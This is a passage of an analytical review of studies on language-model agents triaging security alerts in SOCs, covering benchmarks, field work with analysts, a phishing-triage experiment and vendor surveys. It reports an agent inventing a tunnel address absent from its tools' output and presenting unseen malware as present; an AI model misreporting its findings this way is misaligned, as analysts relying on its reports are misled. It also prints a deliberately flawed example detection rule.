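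Error rates also depend on which attacks and false alarms the researchers chose. SIABENCH's attacks include floods of traffic and password guessing, which leave plenty of evidence in a capture. A company can't expect the error rate from any of these tests to hold for its own alerts.

SIR-Bench shows that a system can miss few attacks and still have little evidence for its verdicts. Its 794 cases use test cloud accounts to replay patterns from real incidents. Begimher and colleagues warn that an agent could score well by learning that certain kinds of alert are usually real, so they also count the facts it finds that were not in the alert. Their agent caught 97.1% of attacks, compared with the 85–90% they estimate for experienced human analysts. It found only 41.9% of the facts that experts expected it to discover, and the paper's breakdown by type of attack implies an average closer to 34%.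 The agent did worst on malware, where it escalated more than half of the benign cases. The logs it could search record requests to the cloud service but not activity inside a machine.

### CORTEX and its written playbooks

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that also divides triage between several agents, but by type of alert instead of by side of an argument. A behaviour-analysis agent sends each alert to one or more workflows, such as those for unusual logins, new user accounts or PowerShell commands. An evidence agent in each workflow looks up user records and logs. A final agent combines the findings and escalates the alert if any workflow marks it for escalation.

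The test used investigations from working SOCs and scored the model's answers against human analysts' final decisions. According to the published prompts, the model was GPT-5 mini, from August 2025.

| System | F1 on alerts that needed action | False-positive rate | Tokens | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 seconds |
| One agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 seconds |
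| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 seconds |

CORTEX did better than a single agent with the same tools, but used more than five times as many tokens. Wei and colleagues define recall but don't report it, so we don't know how many alerts about real attacks it closed. Their definition of the false-positive rate is confusing because it refers to wrong verdicts of "non-actionable", which would normally be false negatives.

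Much of the gain may come from rules people wrote in advance. The workflow for SharePoint files escalates an alert if its risk score is above 1,000 and closes it otherwise. The workflow for unusual Salesforce logins escalates after three recent alerts of that kind. A few lines of ordinary code could make both decisions. If the single agents had only general instructions and a few examples, the comparison partly measures the value of the playbook, much as AIDA's results partly measure the value of the Strategist's instructions.

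A written rule can also close the alert for a real attack, however carefully the final agent combines the findings. CORTEX's PowerShell workflow escalates a malicious command only if the user is an administrator. If an intruder ran the same command from an ordinary employee's account, the attack would be missed unless another workflow caught it.

Escalating an alert if any agent objects also has a drawback. In ALERT-BENCH, 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five ordinary methods. A company that combined the methods this way would have missed 12% of attack alerts instead of 40%, but its analysts would have received 143 false alarms instead of one.

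### Alerts from a working SOC

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested triage on alerts from a large company's SOC. Its system writes its own playbook, which the paper calls a skill. The model studies 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, drafts instructions, tests them and revises them after its mistakes. The system keeps the version that closes the most benign alerts while still catching every past alert that the analysts escalated.

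The table shows how DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, then performed on 150 later alerts of each kind. The shares of benign alerts closed are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Kind of alert | Real threats, of 150 | Threats caught, without and with the skill | Benign alerts closed, without and with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 98%, 100% | 11%, 34% |
| Suspicious program on a computer | 60 | 77%, 81% | 68%, 76% |
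| Theft of password hashes | 19 | 83%, 100% | 51%, 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100%, 100% | 88%, 98% |

The skill helped on most measures, but the version for suspicious programs, which caught every threat among the 100 past alerts, missed about 12 of the 60 later ones. Perfect recall on old alerts therefore doesn't guarantee perfect recall on new ones. Chen and colleagues recommend checking a sample of closed alerts and rewriting the skill when a missed threat turns up.

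They also tried two general methods for improving instructions, GEPA and ACE, which optimize for accuracy and can reduce recall as a result. On suspicious programs, the model caught 49% of threats with GEPA's instructions and 58% with ACE's, compared with 77% with no local instructions.

In this test, an alert counts as a threat if the analysts escalated it. If they wrongly closed an alert from a real attack, the answer key lists it as benign, and a model that made the same mistake would get credit for it.

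## Language models at work with human analysts

An analyst who reads a model's verdict before closing an alert has a chance to catch its mistakes. How often analysts catch them depends on whether they check the model's evidence or come to accept whatever it writes.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked regular shifts as Tier 1 analysts while the team built an agent called the Companion. For the last four months, analysts with at least six months' experience could use it on real tickets, which are the SOC's records of alerts and what analysts did about them.

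To investigate a ticket about a campus computer that contacted a suspicious outside address, the Companion looks up the address in threat intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the computer that contacted it, and then identifies the device and its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The Companion can only read data, so a bad run can waste time but can't close a ticket or disconnect anything. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model from 2026.

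The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets up to July 31, 2026. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of these tickets. Analysts used the drafted text word for word in 35 reports, used part of it in 63, and wrote the other ten themselves. The median similarity between draft and final report was 96.7%. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50% on this scale, because it mentions the same addresses and machines as the draft.

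Analysts were less willing to accept the Companion's judgement than its text. They agreed with its verdict on 72 tickets (67%), and on 34 they deleted the action it recommended, often keeping the rest of the draft. These counts follow from the published totals:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
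| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. Both attackers and students use these tunnels. The analysts knew that they are common on this campus, but the Companion had no tool that could have provided this information.

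In all seven outright disagreements, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the model. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their internet address. The alert fired because some data-stealing malware uses such sites, and the alert linked to a background page about one such program. The Companion reported that malware as if it were on the computer, although its own search had found no matching activity there.

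The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched the signature of an attacker's control server. The traffic came from large cloud providers, and the reputation services had no negative reports on the addresses. The Companion gave more weight to the signature, and the analysts to the block. The two verdicts may not conflict, since blocked traffic can be malicious and still need no further action.

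The most troubling error was an invented web address. Cloudflare tunnel names consist of four common words joined by hyphens. On one ticket about such a tunnel, the Companion listed a name in that form as suspicious, but the name appeared neither in the alert nor in its tools' output. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the name had come from.

The researchers see this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. A single catch is weak evidence for that, because analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. They did some checking elsewhere, since they added their own screenshots to 51 reports.

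### Agreement with analysts and accuracy

The 67% figure measures agreement, not accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require establishing independently what happened in each case. These analysts' verdicts can't provide that check, because the analysts read the model's draft before deciding and were influenced by it.

Any attacks that the Companion called benign would be in the first row of the table, where analysts accepted all 38 of its verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but the table would look the same if three of those tickets had been real intrusions and the analysts had trusted the draft each time.

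Disagreement between the model and the analysts is as hard to interpret as agreement. The model had no information about the campus, so "uncertain" was a reasonable answer to the tunnel alerts, but each such answer lowers the agreement rate.

The tickets were also not a random sample, because analysts chose which ones to give the Companion and may have kept the unusual ones for themselves. Analysts could rewrite the Companion's instructions to follow their own routines. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% on the 55 tickets with rewritten instructions, compared with 69.8% on the 38 tickets with the original instructions. An analyst will naturally like a report that follows their own routine, but the report may have the same gaps as the routine.

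Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges, and suggest hiring others to redo some tickets. If they did so without seeing the drafts, their results on even a sample of the 38 benign tickets would be better evidence about missed attacks than all the agreement figures.

Analysts cared about evidence. At first the Companion reported its lookups only as text, and analysts used it on three tickets in four weeks. On May 28 the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the next 105 reports, and over the last four weeks they used the Companion on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Other changes, such as a new report layout in July, probably contributed to this growth.

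A screenshot is hard evidence that a lookup took place, because the model can't produce the image itself, but it doesn't show that the lookup was relevant. In the malware case, the Companion had looked up the malware's hash, so a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but would have given no information about the computer under investigation.

The three main users believed the Companion saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30–50%. The figure is rough because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets take by hand. One analyst said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This suggests the tool was useful, but relying on it this way also leaves fewer tickets that people have judged without its help.

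### Requests for explanations and for verdicts

The Companion gives a verdict on every ticket, whether or not the analyst wants one. An earlier study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), shows what analysts ask for when they choose the question. It examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the study is still one of the few records of how analysts use a model at work.

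About 31% of the queries were about commands, often in the form "what does [x] do". Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as "make this better", and 11% were about scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and those came from seven people.

Analysts' use of GPT-4 grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 a day in early 2024. The number using it in a given month rose from 4 to 25. Eleven analysts accounted for much of the growth, and one person sent about 600 queries. Commands and writing were the main uses throughout. Other uses also increased, but the numbers are too small to say much about them.

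Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. This may be partly because GPT-4 lacked the information to judge alerts well, and the analysts presumably knew that. It had no access to the company's logs or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

A reply to a request for an explanation can also imply a verdict. GPT-4's replies about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended what to do next. An analyst who asks what a command does, and reads that it tries to log in without a password, has little need to ask whether it is malicious. The 4% therefore measures only how often analysts asked for a verdict, and replies may have influenced their verdicts much more often.

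The researchers did not grade GPT-4's answers, so the study can't show how many errors analysts caught. It has limited evidence of how they reacted to errors. One analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it despite apparent mistakes. Of the 13 who stopped within two months, nine had shown no sign of frustration.

Analysts express a similar preference in interviews. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports on 25 SOC practitioners, most of whom valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence. A majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis, and over-reliance was a central worry. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what practitioners write about these tools on Reddit. According to Banstola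 and colleagues, that study and a separate set of 28 interviews found substantial use alongside doubts about reliability.

### Expert review of generated detection rules

A mistake in a detection rule can do more damage than a mistake in a single verdict, because the rule applies to every connection that passes the sensor. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked security experts to assess, write and modify rules with a language model's help.

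The system gives open models a description of the vulnerability, an inventory of the network and, where available, exploit code. The model writes a detection rule, and a program checks whether the detection engine accepts it and returns any errors to the model for repair. Models with at least 70 billion parameters consistently wrote valid rules, while those with 4 billion or fewer were largely useless.

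The ten experts nevertheless judged the rules only partly fit for use. Many were not specific enough, and the logic was wrong in 12% of cases. An invented rule for the SharePoint attack shows how a valid rule can fail:

```
alert http $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (msg:"SharePoint ToolPane exploit";
  http.method; content:"POST"; http.uri; content:"/ToolPane.aspx"; sid:1000001;)
```

Suricata should accept this rule, but the addresses are reversed. The rule matches requests leaving the company's network, whereas the attack came from outside. Swapping them would fix this, but the rule would still be too general, because it would also fire when an administrator used that page from home.

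The experts saw language models as aids for drafting and checking, but doubted that the models could write rules on their own. They gave the system 67 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. This is close to the usual average of about 68, though the researchers call it favourable.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Di Filippo and colleagues contacted 137 people, got 17 responses and used the ten from the most expert respondents. Some of the people they contacted had published research on generating rules automatically. The 12% also depends on what the experts noticed, so the true share of faulty rules could be higher.

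Still, a rule is easier to check than a verdict, because a team can test a draft rule on recorded traffic that includes the attack, and on a normal week's traffic, before using it. The test on the attack traffic would expose the reversed addresses even if the reviewer had trusted the model completely.

### When the model says "safe"

To know how well people check a model, one needs its catch rate:

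catch rate = model errors that people corrected ÷ all the errors the model made

Field records can supply the first number but rarely the second, because unnoticed errors are recorded as agreement. Researchers can measure both in an experiment by planting the errors.

Analysts told by a neural network that something was safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without its advice, according to *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site. The likely source is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft experiment with closely matching figures. It tested an agent that Microsoft sells for sorting suspicious emails reported by employees.

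The experiment randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group sorted emails without help. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and its reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know an agent was involved. The analysts could earn more by being fast and accurate, and a malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one.

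The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono created errors by changing some verdicts and attaching plausible but false reasons. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message might carry the explanation the agent had written for a real one. Each queue of 25 emails had one malicious email labelled "safe" and one harmless email labelled "malicious".

The table shows how often analysts were wrong about each kind of email. The control group did not see the agent's verdicts.

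| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe", wrongly | 46% | 17% |
| "Safe", rightly | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| "Malicious", rightly | 12% | 18% |

The "three times" figure comes from the first row, where the actual ratio is 2.7. Each analyst saw only one such email, so about 26 of 56 analysts missed the attack, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that analysts simply followed the agent when its verdict was "malicious".

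Trusting a "safe" verdict also prevented many false alarms. In a queue with 19 correct "safe" verdicts and one wrong one, the agent's advice prevented about four false alarms (19 × 0.21) and added about 0.29 missed attacks. That is a good trade only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms, and a successful phishing email can easily do more.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the agent's verdict from the effect of email order. Analysts who saw the agent's advice always saw the email wrongly marked "safe" after the flagged ones, while the control group saw it at a random point. The third group had the same order as the advised group but no verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the two effects, but the paper compares miss rates only for the other two groups. Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than the planted ones, which came from malicious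 emails that the agent had recognised. An email that fools the agent might also fool more people.

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers safe without human review, which is how the product already works. He argues that analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway, so reviewing them brings little benefit for the time it takes. With this arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many if its precision and recall were both 80% and a fifth of the emails were malicious.

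But the study's own figures suggest that reviewing the emails labelled "safe" would catch more malicious ones. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they catch 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%. If analysts also read the "safe" emails and catch 54% of the agent's misses, they add 0.20 × 0.54, or 11 percentage points. A company would have to weigh that gain against the work of reading several times as many emails.

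Human review can't make up for a poor model either. In laboratory tests with GPT-4.1, the best of the five ordinary methods that Tsegai and colleagues tried dismissed 40.4% of attack alerts. If analysts reviewed every dismissal and missed 46% of the errors, as they did with these emails, about 19% of attack alerts (0.404 × 0.46) would still go uninvestigated. Analysts could catch quite a different share of errors in SIEM alerts, since checking one alert may take several searches.

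The model's stated confidence would help analysts decide what to review only if it were reliable, and in the tests on threat reports it usually wasn't.

### Surveys of adoption and trust

Surveys reach far more workplaces than field studies or experiments, but security vendors paid for most of the recent surveys. Many also cover "AI" in general, which can include anomaly detectors that predate language models.

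The SANS training institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 executives. The security company Dataminr was a sponsor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. SANS warns that analysts often turn to these tools on their own, without an agreed way to validate the results. Such a SOC may have no record of the model's answers, so nobody could calculate a catch rate afterwards.

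Adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports on a survey of 250 security professionals by Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. The survey found that 96% were using or evaluating AI, a figure that includes anyone running a trial. Kelly's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (November 2026) reports that a survey by Dropzone AI, a competitor, found 39% using AI in full production.

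The surveys also disagree about how many alerts go uninvestigated, which is the problem these companies offer to solve. The share is 28% in Prophet's survey and 55% in Dropzone's. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) describes a survey of 649 practitioners, commissioned by the security company Crogl, in which it was 63%. Antipov reports the same figure from a survey of 1,450 people by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection. Different samples and definitions could explain the range, but few SOCs should plan around any one of these numbers.

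Figures on trust need even more care. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 500 professionals. In the survey, 97% felt positive about AI, but executives were 1.6 times as likely as operational managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their data. Feeling positive about AI implies much less trust than being willing to let it close alerts.

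In a second SANS survey, from July 2026, 63% of respondents reported real shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* says this leaves "only 37% who actually trust it". Swimlane, which sells security automation, appears to have reached 37% by subtracting 63% from 100%. But someone can know a tool's faults and still trust it for some tasks, or distrust it without having seen it fail. Bromiley, the SANS report's lead author, works at Prophet Security (*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, 2026).

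Respondents to a survey of about 200 SOCs in early 2026 were less enthusiastic. According to CyberSensus's summary of the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, 10% reported excellent value from AI and 19% good value. The other 71% reported "some value or none at all", a category that doesn't separate modest value from none.

Surveys can show how common these tools are, whether a SOC has a procedure for reviewing their output, and what worries the staff. But people can't report mistakes they never noticed, so surveys can't show how many errors get past reviewers. Reviewers can miss errors even when they know the model makes them. Microsoft told the analysts in its experiment that about one in twenty "safe" verdicts would be wrong, and nearly half of them still missed the wrong verdict in their queue.
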